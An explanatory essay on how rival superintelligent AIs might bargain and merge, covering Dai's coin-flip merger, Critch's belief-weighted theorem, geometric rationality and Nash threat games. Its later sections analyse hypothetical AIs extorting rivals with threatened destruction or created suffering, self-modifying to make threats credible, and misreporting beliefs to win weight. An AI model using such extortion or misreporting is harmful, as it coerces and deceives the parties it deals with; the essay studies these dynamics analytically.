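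Economists knew this problem from a debate about fairness. Segal's *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections* presents Diamond's 1967 criticism of Harsanyi's theorem. Two people need the same kidney, and each has a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it. Giving it to either person produces a total of 1, and so does flipping a coin, which gives each an expected 0.5. A planner who maximizes the sum therefore has no reason to flip. Diamond found this strange because the flip seems fairer. Each of Dai's AIs can refuse the merger, so both have a reason to insist on the coin even though neither cares about fairness.

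Dai concluded that two AIs that are rational by the standard definition may refuse to merge into another rational AI and yet agree to merge into an "irrational" one. If so, we shouldn't expect the AIs that remain after such bargains to obey standard decision theory. Dai's explanation was that the theory describes the decisions of individuals, while an AI may have to represent a group, either because it came out of a merger or because its designers meant it to serve many people. (Dai gave a second example, in which the parties' beliefs differ instead of their goals. It belongs with the case of Alice and Bob's cake, below.)

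### Flip first, build afterwards

The two AIs can get the lottery without building an irrational successor. They hand their resources to a mechanism they both trust, which flips a coin and then builds an ordinary maximizer of whichever goal won. The successor doesn't have to prefer lotteries, because the lottery is over before it exists. The AIs must hand over their resources before the flip, or the loser could still go to war.

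The parents could instead build the successor before flipping the coin and give it the goal "paperclips if the coin lands heads, staples if it lands tails". This is a valid utility function under standard decision theory. But with the figures above, the successor would succeed 95 percent of the time after heads and 94 percent after tails, so it would have a reason to rig the coin in favor of heads. The parents would need a coin that their successor cannot influence.

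These replies considerably weaken Dai's conclusion. As a group, the two AIs do prefer a lottery to either of its outcomes, which no single expected-utility maximizer would. But anything they build need not have that preference.

### The same problem with iron and tin

The difficulty also arises for AIs with ordinary linear values, because weights cannot single out a point on a straight stretch of the Pareto frontier. It therefore does not depend on the 60 percent threshold, which one could dismiss as contrived.

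In the iron and tin case, a paperclip AI with a 70 percent chance of winning a war gets 2.16 units in the Nash solution, and the thumbtack AI gets 1.68. The weight on paperclips is then exactly twice the weight on thumbtacks, so the successor is indifferent between using the tin for 1 paperclip and using it for 2 thumbtacks. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the outcomes (2, 2), (2.16, 1.68) and (3, 0) all score 2, as does everything between them. The successor might choose the outcome the two AIs agreed on, or it might make no thumbtacks. With a slightly lower weight on paperclips it would always choose (2, 2), and with a slightly higher one it would always choose (3, 0).

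In the comments on *Complete Class* (abramdemski, 2018), jessicata made the general point about arguments that derive weighted sums from the Pareto principle. After a Nash bargain, one can always find weights that make the result optimal, but other results may be equally good under those weights. The weights then justify the choice after the fact but did not produce it. abramdemski basically agreed.

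In the same discussion, cousin_it proposed a recipe for reaching every point on the frontier:

- Ordinary weighted sums reach the corners, such as (2, 2).
- A second-ranked goal breaks ties. A successor could maximize the weighted sum and, among the outcomes that tie, choose the one with the most thumbtacks. This selects an end of a straight stretch.
- For points in the middle of a stretch, the parties draw at random which of these functions the successor will have.

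jessicata replied that the tie-breaking step looks unnecessary, because any point on a flat face is a mixture of its corners. cousin_it had in mind frontiers where a straight stretch passes smoothly into a curve, so that its end is not a corner and no weights pick it out alone. jessicata accepted this. Neither metal has such a frontier, so here the AIs could skip that step. Tie-breaking alone would also not produce a deal in Dai's example, since a rule that favours staples in a tie hands the whole universe to staples, and the paperclip AI would refuse.

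For the 70-30 bargain, the AIs could agree on an 84 percent chance that the successor's weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which leads to (2, 2), and a 16 percent chance that they are 0.7 and 0.3, which leads to (3, 0). The expected result is 0.84 × 2 + 0.16 × 3 = 2.16 paperclips and 0.84 × 2 = 1.68 thumbtacks, as agreed. Either way, the successor is an ordinary maximizer with a definite preference about the tin.

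Drawing the weights at random is much better here than drawing a single winner. A 70-30 lottery between a pure paperclip maximizer and a pure thumbtack maximizer would give the parents an expected 2.1 and 0.9, because the winner would also use the metal that is wrong for its product. Dai's example has no such loss, and the two procedures are the same.

None of this is necessary if the frontier is curved. When both AIs get diminishing returns from every resource, each point on the frontier has its own weights, and a successor with those weights picks only that point. So how often superintelligences would need the coin depends on whether their values are close to linear or have thresholds like Dai's.

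### What the draw leaves behind

Dai's two AIs agree to a coin flip that gives each side about half the chances, so the merger model predicts a universe that contains one party's project and nothing that the other wanted. Someone who expected evenly matched parties to produce a successor that cares about both paperclips and staples would be wrong whichever side won the flip. That estimate would be right only as an average over many such bargains. An observer who met the successor later could not tell that there had been a bargain, since a paperclip maximizer wants the same thing whether it won a coin flip or a war.

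With iron and tin at 70-30, the draw leaves a 16 percent chance that nobody ever makes a thumbtack. The AIs could instead write a fixed rule into the successor that 16 percent of the tin goes to paperclips and 84 percent to thumbtacks. This gives the same 2.16 and 1.68 with certainty, and since both AIs have linear values, neither cares which method they use. Bargaining theory therefore predicts how much each party can expect, but not whether both parties' values survive. The AIs would choose whichever method is more convenient, but anyone else with an interest in the outcome, such as a human who would rather see some of everything, might care a great deal about the choice.

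### Is it rational to maximize a product?

Another response is to accept Dai's conclusion and build a successor that is irrational under standard decision theory. The researcher Scott Garrabrant has developed this idea as geometric rationality, which *Unpacking geometric rationality* (2025) explains step by step. The successor uses Nash's formula for every decision, maximizing the product of its members' expected utilities, measured from what each would get alone. Suppose Dai's AIs would both fail without a deal, and the successor chooses paperclips with probability p and staples otherwise. The product is then p × (1 − p). Certain paperclips and certain staples both score 0, while an even coin flip scores 0.25, so the successor prefers the coin flip to either certain outcome.

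It pays for this by breaking the axiom of independence, one of the conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If an agent prefers A to B, the axiom requires it also to prefer "C with some probability, otherwise A" to "C with the same probability, otherwise B". Garrabrant's counterexample is a married couple deciding where to live. Here it is with invented utilities:

| City | Wife | Husband | Product |
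|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| San Francisco | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta. Then the husband gets an even chance of a job in San Francisco, and they need a plan in case he doesn't get it. If the fallback is Boston, the wife's expected utility is 1 and the husband's is 7, for a product of 7. If it is Atlanta, their expected utilities are 2 and 5.5, for a product of 11. The couple switches to Atlanta because the chance of San Francisco already gives the husband a high expected utility. A fixed weighted sum cannot produce this reversal, since San Francisco adds the same amount to both plans.

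The usual objection is that someone could exploit the couple. The couple would pay a little to change their fallback from Boston to Atlanta. If the job then fell through, they would face a direct choice between the two cities, prefer Boston, and pay again to change back. A merged successor could do worse. After the coin lands on staples, making staples gives paperclips no chance, so the product is 0, while flipping again scores 0.25. A successor that considered only its current options would keep flipping and never build anything.

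Garrabrant answers that the couple should turn down the second trade. They chose Atlanta as part of a plan that was fair to both, and the bad news about the job doesn't make the plan less fair. Similarly, the successor has to remember that it has already flipped. This blocks the exploitation. The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that independence follows if an agent always carries out its plans and, at each step, considers only what is still possible. Garrabrant gives up the second condition. *Unpacking geometric rationality* calls the couple's behaviour wisdom but raises two concerns: what the agent should do now depends on outcomes that are no longer possible, and discovering a new option can reverse its preference between two old ones.

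It matters whether the successor multiplies actual or expected amounts. Suppose it can make 45 crates each of paperclips and thumbtacks, or flip a coin and make 100 crates of one of them. With linear values, both parents prefer the flip, which is worth an expected 50 crates to each. A successor that maximizes the product of the crates it actually makes will refuse, because the flip always leaves one of the two amounts at zero. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* warns of a similar problem with adding a term for equality to an AI's utility function, which is that the AI may then make a choice that everyone it serves disagrees with. Garrabrant's successor multiplies expected amounts, so it compares 50 × 50 with 45 × 45 and flips the coin, as its parents would want.

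*Geometric UDT* tries to keep both the product and standard decision theory. It considers an AI that thinks humans are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and that fixes its policy before seeing any evidence about which. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 to humans who value rainbows, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 to humans who value puppies. Humans who value rainbows want them just as much in the world where humans turned out to value puppies, and the same holds for puppies in the rainbow world. Always making rainbows has an expected utility of 100, against 95 for making whatever the evidence shows humans want. So the AI makes rainbows even for people who clearly want puppies, much as Dai's successor abandons staples.

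The proposed remedy is to let the two hypotheses bargain, starting from the policy that follows the evidence, and to maximize the product of their gains. The resulting policy is on the Pareto frontier, so by the standard theory it is optimal under some set of probabilities, though not the ones the AI believes. In this example, the probabilities that make it optimal would be 9/19 for rainbows and 10/19 for puppies. But jessicata's objection applies again, because under those probabilities always making rainbows scores exactly as well as following the evidence, so the fair policy is not the only optimal one. The post also acknowledges that the product fails when one hypothesis wants the exact opposite of another. Neither can gain without the other losing, so no acceptable policy scores above zero, and the rule cannot favor even a change that would help every other hypothesis.

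Lee, Kondor and Ngo's *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* finds an advantage for geometric methods in a related setting. It represents agents as probability distributions over outcomes and proves that averaging the distributions can never leave every member strictly better off. A weighted geometric average can, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. The paper measures welfare with a logarithmic score for probabilities, so the result does not transfer directly to bargaining over matter. It does fit the staple case, where there are only two outcomes that anyone wants.

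It is less clear whether an agent that violates independence could last. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* tentatively suggests, using an idea from Garrabrant, that economies may be an example. People who care a lot about some event spend money preparing for it, which leaves them with less influence if it doesn't happen. Adding a chance of the event therefore changes the economy's preferences for the case where it never occurs, yet economies become more capable over time. However, the parties in an economy keep their own goals and property, so an economy is closer to a partition with trade than to a merger.

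Even a stable product-maximizer would not guarantee that both parents' values survive. If the AIs have linear values and use the same metal, splitting it evenly gives each the same expected amount as awarding all of it by a coin flip, so the product is also the same. Garrabrant's successor would be indifferent between the two options, as its parents were.

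## Alice and Bob's cake: weights that move when the parties disagree about facts

The paperclip AI and the staple AI want different things, but they agree on the odds. Parties who disagree about the odds as well can also gain by betting against each other, but a successor with fixed weights cannot settle their bets. Critch showed this in 2017 with an example about a cake. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a slightly simpler version.

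Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to come across a cake. It can give the whole cake to one of them or split it evenly between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will see a green one. They know each other's opinions and still disagree.

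If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose they instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from this, and so does Bob by his own beliefs, so both prefer the bet.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't carry out the bet. Since the color makes no difference to how much either of them enjoys the cake, the best choice is the same for both colors:

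| Alice's weight (Bob has the rest) | What happens to the cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Bob gets all of it | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Each gets half | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Alice gets all of it | 30 | 0 |

At exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between halving the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could choose between them based on the color. But Alice would never get more than half. The same goes for Bob at 2/3. Whatever the weight, at least one of them expects 20 or less, compared with 27 from the bet.

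### The theorem

Critch's theorem covers any machine that makes a series of observations and choices on behalf of two parties. If its policy is Pareto optimal, or in other words on the Pareto frontier, then at each step it must choose the action that maximizes

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. P₁(observations) is the probability that party 1's original beliefs gave to the machine's observations so far, given what the machine did. E₁[U₁] is the utility that party 1 would expect from the action after updating its beliefs on those observations. The machine therefore judges each party's interests by that party's beliefs and multiplies each party's weight by how well that party predicted the observations. If the parties share all their beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal and cancel, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed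 weighted sum as a special case.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 1:1. If the robot sees a red cake, it multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so the ratio becomes 9:1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 9 × 30 = 270, against 9 × 20 + 1 × 20 = 200 for cutting it in half and 30 for giving it all to Bob. If the cake is green, the ratio becomes 1:9 and Bob gets the whole cake. Any starting ratio between 2:9 and 9:2 produces the same bet.

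By the earlier argument from lotteries between policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, calculated before the machine starts. Each party's expected utility is a sum over everything the machine might observe, and each term is multiplied by the probability that party gives to the observation. The terms for a red cake are therefore multiplied by 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Once the machine has seen a red cake, only those terms still matter, so the weights seem to have moved toward Alice, although the original weights have not changed.

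Critch also describes the machine as a single agent that is unsure which of two worlds it lives in. In one world, Alice's beliefs are right and only her utility counts. In the other, the same is true of Bob. The starting weights are the agent's initial probabilities for the two worlds, and a red cake raises the probability of Alice's world from 50 to 90 percent. Neither world is real, but an ordinary expected-utility maximizer can settle the bets if its beliefs include this fiction. Critch speculates that a person whose outlook was a compromise of this kind might experience the shift as finding the answer to a moral question.

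In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this type and ran it on a grid with two goal squares. Party 1 wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move succeeds. Party 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five fails and lands the agent on an unintended square. In a world where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each success multiplied party 1's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight successes that weight had risen about sixfold, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a world that matched party 2's beliefs, the same agent's first move failed. Party 1 had considered that impossible, so its weight fell to zero, and no later observation could have restored it.

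### Dai's locked safe

Dai had already noticed in 2008 that differing beliefs complicate mergers. In Dai's second example, two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Each try costs $1. The contents are worth 3 units of utility to each AI, and the best other use of $1 is worth 2 units. Each AI is 90 percent sure that it has guessed the combination, but the guesses differ because the AIs started from different assumptions.

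If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, more than the 2 it would get by keeping its dollar. If they merge into an AI that averages their beliefs, the merged AI gives each guess a 45 percent chance. A try is then worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so the merged AI leaves the safe shut. Both AIs foresee this and refuse to merge.

Whether Critch's rule repairs the deal depends on who gets the contents after a merger, which Dai left open. Suppose the AIs have different goals and the successor can use the contents for either goal. It can then spend both dollars and use the contents for the goal of the AI whose guess opened the lock. Each AI expects 2.7 by its own beliefs, the same as if it had stayed separate, so neither expects to lose by merging. But if the successor had to divide the contents equally, neither AI could get more than 1.5, and both would rather keep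 their dollars.

The repair also fails if the two AIs have the same goal, because Critch's formula then multiplies one utility function by two sets of probabilities. This amounts to averaging the beliefs, and the successor leaves the safe shut. But both AIs should prefer this to trying separately. Each thinks the other's dollar would almost certainly be wasted, so it expects at most 3 units from two separate tries and 4 from keeping both dollars. Dai's example is a problem for mergers, then, only when the AIs want the contents for different purposes.

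### The better forecaster takes over

A merged successor that follows Critch's rule could come to serve mainly the party whose predictions proved best, even if the parties disagreed only slightly. Suppose two AIs merge with equal weights, and one thinks a certain kind of event happens 60 percent of the time while the other thinks 50 percent. If it happens in 600 of the first 1,000 trials, the ratio of their weights will be more than 500 million to one in favor of the first.

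Economists have found the same pattern in markets. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) describes traders who can bet on every future event. In its leading example, each trader's share of total wealth changes exactly as a Bayesian's confidence in that trader's theory would. The share held by the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth approaches 100 percent, even if nobody's beliefs are correct.

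Patience affects which traders survive, but what they like to consume hardly does. Blume and Easley score each trader by taking the logarithm of the trader's discount factor (the value of next period's utility relative to this period's) and subtracting a measure of how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. They show that any trader without the highest score eventually vanishes. In the 60-50 example, an accurate trader who discounts the future by 4 percent per period would lose to an inaccurate one who discounts it by 1 percent.

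*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that this holds for Pareto-optimal allocations in general but can fail in incomplete markets, where traders cannot insure against or bet on everything. Similarly, a successor that can't make its plans depend on an observation can't settle bets about it.

The starting weights alone therefore do not determine which values last. Predicting those values also requires knowing which party understood the world better, and there is no obvious reason why good forecasters should have good values. However, a change in the weights affects only the resources that the successor has not yet committed, so the starting weights would matter a great deal if it committed most of the reachable galaxies in its first year. The weights also stop moving once the parties' beliefs make the same predictions.

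Linear values make the shift more abrupt. Suppose the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, with their 100 tonnes of metal, merge with equal weights. They disagree about one upcoming observation, which the paperclip AI considers 51 percent likely and the thumbtack AI 49 percent. Their best deal is to use all the metal for paperclips if it happens and for thumbtacks if it doesn't. Each AI then expects 51 crates instead of 50. Dai's paperclip and staple AIs could also replace their fair coin with an event they disagree about, and each would expect better than even odds.

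A party that has lost such a bet would like to leave the deal. Desai and colleagues measured this in their grid world by simulating how much reward the losing party still expected at each step. Party 2's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned away from goal 2, then dropped sharply. Critch and Russell note that such a contract helps only if the parties keep to it after its bets are settled. After a full merger, the loser can't leave the deal or undo its loss.

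### What the theorem leaves open

Critch lists several problems that a real negotiation would have to solve. The theorem does not account for what the parties could get without a deal. A machine that serves only Alice is Pareto optimal, because any change would make her worse off, but Bob would never agree to build it. The starting weights therefore have to come from bargaining. Critch also suggests altering the utility functions very slightly to curve any straight stretch of the frontier, where the weights do not determine a single outcome.

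Private information is harder to deal with, because the theorem assumes that each party knows what the other believes and has already taken it into account. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she may want to trade for the information, perhaps by accepting a lower weight. Critch leaves the design of such a trade to future work. He considers it even harder to get a machine to learn the parties' beliefs and goals, which nobody can simply write down, and then to make sure that the parties have no reason to misreport them. For example, Alice might exaggerate how well she could do without Bob to get a higher weight.

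The rule can reward a party for lying about its beliefs, although one of the conference reviewers of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* thought it would discourage this because it rewards whoever explains the observations best. Suppose Alice and Bob value cake linearly and have already settled on equal weights. Bob honestly reports a 10 percent chance of red, and Alice privately thinks it is 20 percent. If she reports 20 percent, she gets the cake only when it is red. If she claims to think 5 percent, she gets it whenever it is green, because her stated probability of green is 0.95 and Bob's is 0.9. By her own beliefs, the lie raises her chance of getting the cake from 20 to 80 percent.

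Another reviewer doubted that people would accept the arrangement even if everyone were honest, because people often prefer a fair deal to a Pareto-optimal one that favors the other side. This objection seems weaker for AIs that care only about their products.

### Would the disagreement survive a conversation?

We might expect reasonable parties to share their evidence until they agree, which would leave them no reason to bet. Perhaps Alice saw red dye in the kitchen and Bob saw an order for a green cake. Once they tell each other, both might think the odds are about even. The bet would then be worth 15 to each, and they would rather have half the cake.

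Even hearing another person's conclusion can be enough to change someone's mind. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives an example in which two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Neither sees the other's ball, and each has to say whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. If both have drawn white, each assumes the other's ball is black and answers "odd". Hearing the other's answer, each realizes that the other must also have drawn white, and both correctly switch to "even". Mongin connects this with a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If two people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), their current probabilities must be equal.

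Critch's theorem assumes that the parties have common knowledge of each other's beliefs. Aumann's result implies that they can then disagree only if they started from different probabilities. The theorem therefore applies to disagreements that remain after the parties have talked, and the question is how many of these there would be.

People seem to disagree about facts often. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, take the huge volume of trade in financial markets and the existence of betting markets as signs that people's beliefs differ. Superintelligences could exchange far more evidence than human traders do, but that would not give them the same starting assumptions, which their designers or training might have set differently. They would also have reasons to withhold evidence, since it is useful in the negotiations, and to doubt what the other side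 shows them.

Evidence that both parties examine before the merger changes their beliefs but not their weights, while the same evidence shifts the weights if the successor discovers it later. Two AIs that pooled everything they knew before merging would therefore build a successor with steadier priorities than two that merged without doing so.

### Spurious unanimity

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet, but only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the cake. The bet gives one of them 30 and the other nothing, whatever the cake's color, while an even split gives them 40 in total. Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an outside observer no reason to endorse what the parties agree on.

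Mongin's main example is a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-modernizing neighbor. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect it to end their old way of life. The others expect it to add a little convenience and change nothing else, and they want it for that reason. Everyone favors the bridge, but their reasons contradict each other. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives an example closer to rival AIs bargaining, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

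Spurious unanimity is also behind a series of impossibility theorems. Suppose a planner has one set of beliefs and one utility function, and always respects unanimous preferences. If the individuals differ in both beliefs and tastes, the planner generally has to ignore some of them. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) extends this result to people who consider many probabilities possible but some more plausible than others. The planner still has to ignore someone unless there is a probability distribution that everyone considers most plausible, and even a slight difference is enough. Critch's machine avoids these theorems because it uses Alice's beliefs for Alice's interests and Bob's for Bob's, instead of a single set of beliefs for both.

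Other economists have proposed tests for which agreements deserve respect. Gilboa and colleagues require that everyone prefers the deal given their own beliefs, and that they would all still prefer it under some single shared belief. The cake bet fails this test because Alice gains only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. A deal between an entrepreneur who gives her company a 90 percent chance of success and an investor who gives it 30 percent can pass, since both may gain at either figure. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues propose a different test in *Pareto efficiency with different beliefs*: everyone must prefer the deal when it is judged by each party's actual beliefs in turn. The cake bet fails this too, since by Alice's beliefs it is worth only 3 to Bob.

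Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) call an outcome inefficient if it is inefficient under every mixture of the parties' beliefs. The cake bet is inefficient by this standard. If the chance of red is 90 percent, for example, the bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. The robot could instead ignore the color and give Alice the whole cake with a 70 percent chance or halve it with a 30 percent chance, which is still worth 27 to Alice but 6 to Bob. The bet over the 100 tonnes of metal is not inefficient under any shared belief, because it yields 100 crates whatever happens. But no shared belief makes it an improvement for both AIs.

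Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, find that spurious agreement can arise even between people with the same beliefs, if those beliefs are vague. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, both think the chance of some event is between 20 and 80 percent. A reform would give Ann 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and Bob the reverse. Neither will judge the status quo, which gives each of them 0, to be at least as good as the reform, because the reform would be worth 10 to Ann if the chance were 80 percent and 10 to Bob if it were 20 percent. A planner who deferred to their shared reluctance could not favor the status quo, even though the reform leaves the two of them 40 worse off in total whether or not the event happens.

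Kurata and Nakamura's remedy builds on earlier work that requires the group to follow a unanimous preference only where its members' tastes don't conflict. Under that condition, the group adds up its members' utilities with fixed weights and forms its beliefs by averaging theirs. Kurata and Nakamura add that when each member has several plausible probabilities, the group must keep some average of every combination that takes one probability from each member.

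This is close to what Dai's AIs rejected in the example of the safe. The economists ask which agreements a well-meaning planner should respect, while Dai and Critch ask what parties who can refuse would sign. Telling two such parties that at least one of them must be mistaken won't help, because each will assume it is the other. If they remain free to choose the terms, Critch's rule is the better guide to what they will build, even where the economists' tests give an outsider good reason to prefer something else.

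## A button that destroys half of what the other side values: threats and extortion

Parties negotiating a merger can also make it painful to refuse. On LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, one commenter argued that if a war with a paperclip maker would destroy X resources, it is better to merge with it and spend X/2 on paperclips. Another objected that this gives the paperclip maker a reason to become more dangerous, which would start an arms race. The first replied that nobody would need to race, because both sides would factor the predicted losses from a race into their bargaining. The first commenter gave the example of a paperclip maker with a button that could destroy half of the other side's utility, and said the merged AI "will prioritize paperclips more".

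In the earlier cases, the AIs would have gone to war to win something, but pressing the button gains the paperclip maker nothing. The button's only use is to create a threat point, which is a disagreement point that a party shapes on purpose by committing to what it will do if talks fail.

### Nash's threat game

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining solution to bargaining with threats. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, describes the model as having two stages. Each party first chooses a threat and commits to it. Then both make demands, and if they fail to agree, they carry out their threats.

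Suppose the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI are dividing a resource that both value linearly, with the whole resource worth 1 to each. Without a deal, each would get 0.4 and the remaining 0.2 would be wasted. A deal saves that 0.2, which they split equally, so each gets 0.5.

Now the paperclip AI commits to pressing its button if talks fail. Pressing it would halve the thumbtack AI's fallback to 0.2 and lower the paperclip AI's own by 0.05. The threat point is (0.35, 0.2). A deal now yields 0.45 more in total than the threat point, and splitting that gain equally gives the paperclip AI 0.575 and the thumbtack AI 0.425.

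The paperclip AI has gained 0.075 without pressing the button. This is half the difference between the harm that pressing it would do to the rival and the harm it would do to the paperclip AI. In this setting, a threat benefits the threatener if carrying it out would hurt the rival more than it would hurt the threatener. The best threat is the one that would leave the threatener furthest ahead of its rival, even if it left both with very little.

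If the thumbtack AI has the same kind of button, the threat point is (0.15, 0.15) and the split goes back to 0.5 each. The threats cancel out only if the talks succeed. The last column of the table shows results for the case where one negotiation in ten fails for unrelated reasons.

| Who commits to a threat | Agreed split | Average if one negotiation in ten fails |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.49 and 0.49 |
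| Only the paperclip AI | 0.575 and 0.425 | 0.553 and 0.403 |
| Both | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.465 and 0.465 |

Each AI does better by threatening, whatever the other does, but if both threaten, both do worse than if neither had. With these numbers, threatening is worthwhile as long as fewer than 60 percent of negotiations fail.

The threat changes the paperclip AI's share here but not its weight. Both AIs still gain the same amount over the threat point, so Nash's formula still gives weights of 50-50, and the parties would have to write the split into the successor separately. With diminishing returns, the weights change too. If each AI's utility is the square root of the portion it gets, the same threat point gives paperclips a weight of about 0.53 and 57 percent of the resource. With iron and tin, a small threat has no effect, because the Nash solution stays at (2, 2) unless the thumbtack AI's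 fallback drops from 0.96 to below 0.88.

These results depend on the parties being able to commit to their threats. Once talks have failed, the paperclip AI loses 0.05 by pressing the button and gains nothing, so a rival that expects it to act sensibly can ignore the threat. Mao points out that committing to a threat is voluntary, and studies versions of the model in which the parties decide whether to commit. *Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2010) extends the approach to any number of players, but commitment to threats remains a key feature. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem if the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts.

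A full merger happens only once, so neither parent AI has to protect its reputation with the other. But AIs might not need reputations to make their threats believable. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that an AI could make devastating commitments by altering its own code, which no human can do.

### Who is easiest to threaten

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to make extortion less attractive, gives an example in which Alice and Bob start with $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out Bob's savings, which would cost her $500. She demands $1,000 not to press it. This is less than the $4,750 she could demand by Nash's reasoning, which is half the difference between Bob's loss and her cost.

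Bob might also have a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to retaliate, Alice's button effectively does $11,000 of damage to him and $2,500 to her. According to the essay, this makes extortion much less attractive for Alice, because she now has five times as much to lose. In Nash's model, however, her demand falls only to $4,250. The models differ because Nash's parties always reach a deal, whereas an extortionist who thinks the victim might refuse has to consider her own losses.

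How much a threat gains also depends on what the victim values. The worst anyone can do to a thumbtack maker is leave it with no thumbtacks. If the paperclip AI could threaten to do that, and would lose 0.05 by carrying out the threat, it would get 0.675 of the resource instead of 0.575. Suppose instead that the other party also cares about suffering, and that the paperclip AI, for the same loss, could create suffering that this party considers as bad as losing 0.6. The threat point is then (0.35, −0.2), and the paperclip AI gets 0.775.

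The victim can't make a similar threat in return, because nothing is bad for the paperclip AI except having fewer paperclips. The victim might also be unwilling to make threats. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less likely than others to make threats, and could therefore lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat. Extortion can thus shift bargaining power away from those who care about many things and toward ruthless agents with a single goal.

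Fear of a breakdown has a similar effect. In Rasmusen (2020), *Back to Bargaining Basics*, each side chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always raises the risk that the talks collapse. The more risk-averse side gets the smaller share.

### Refusing to give in

An obvious defence is a policy of never giving in. If the paperclip AI knows that the thumbtack AI will refuse, it has no reason to build the button. Giving in once also encourages others to try extortion. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions this as a likely reason many people feel strongly that one shouldn't give in, and cites the public US policy of never paying ransoms to terrorists.

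But the paperclip AI can use the same reasoning. It can commit to pressing the button after any refusal, and a thumbtack AI that foresees this would do better to give in. According to the essay, neither side clearly wins even when both can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The essay also includes an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage. On this argument, a superintelligence has to adapt to a human's commitments because it can see them, while the human can't see the superintelligence's.

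The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested accepting an unfair demand with a probability just low enough that the other side doesn't gain by making it. In the button example, the paperclip AI gets 0.5 if it makes no threat, 0.575 if its threat works, and 0.35 if it has to press the button. The thumbtack AI should therefore give in slightly less than two thirds of the time. The paperclip AI would then average just under 0.5 by threatening, so it has no reason to do so. If it threatens anyway, the thumbtack AI averages about 0.35, compared with 0.2 if it always refused.

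This is an improvement on flat refusal, but about a third of the threats that do get made end with someone pressing the button. The two sides would reach a deal most of the time even with quite different ideas of what is fair, though talks fail more often the further apart those ideas are. If the paperclip AI sincerely believes that it deserves 0.575, the thumbtack AI still turns it down about a third of the time.

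### Changing the rules of bargaining

The parties could adopt a bargaining rule that doesn't reward threats, instead of resisting each threat separately. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* starts from the CoCo value, a rule for parties who can pay each other that sets the fallback by the same logic as Nash's threats. Under the CoCo value, a party can demand $500 if it acquires an option that it doesn't care about but that its rival would pay $1,000 to avoid. Each party therefore has a reason to invent worse ways to hurt the others, even if it never intends to use them.

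Diffractor traces this to an axiom that seems harmless, that having more options should never leave a party with less. The game of Chicken shows why one might reject it. Two drivers head toward each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one car was built without a steering wheel, any sensible opponent will swerve. If that car has a steering wheel, the opponent can insist that its driver swerve some of the time. Similarly, one might pay to avoid harm from a machine that cannot act otherwise, but refuse to pay an agent that could choose not to do harm.

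Diffractor tentatively suggests allowing only fallbacks that neither party would want to change once talks had failed. An agent that presses the button at that point loses 0.05 and gains nothing, so the fallback returns to (0.4, 0.4) and the split to 0.5 each. But many situations have several fallbacks of this kind, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose between them. One commenter also noted that the rule gives agents a reason to change their preferences before the talks. If a paperclip AI made itself want to press the button, the rule would allow pressing it as a fallback.

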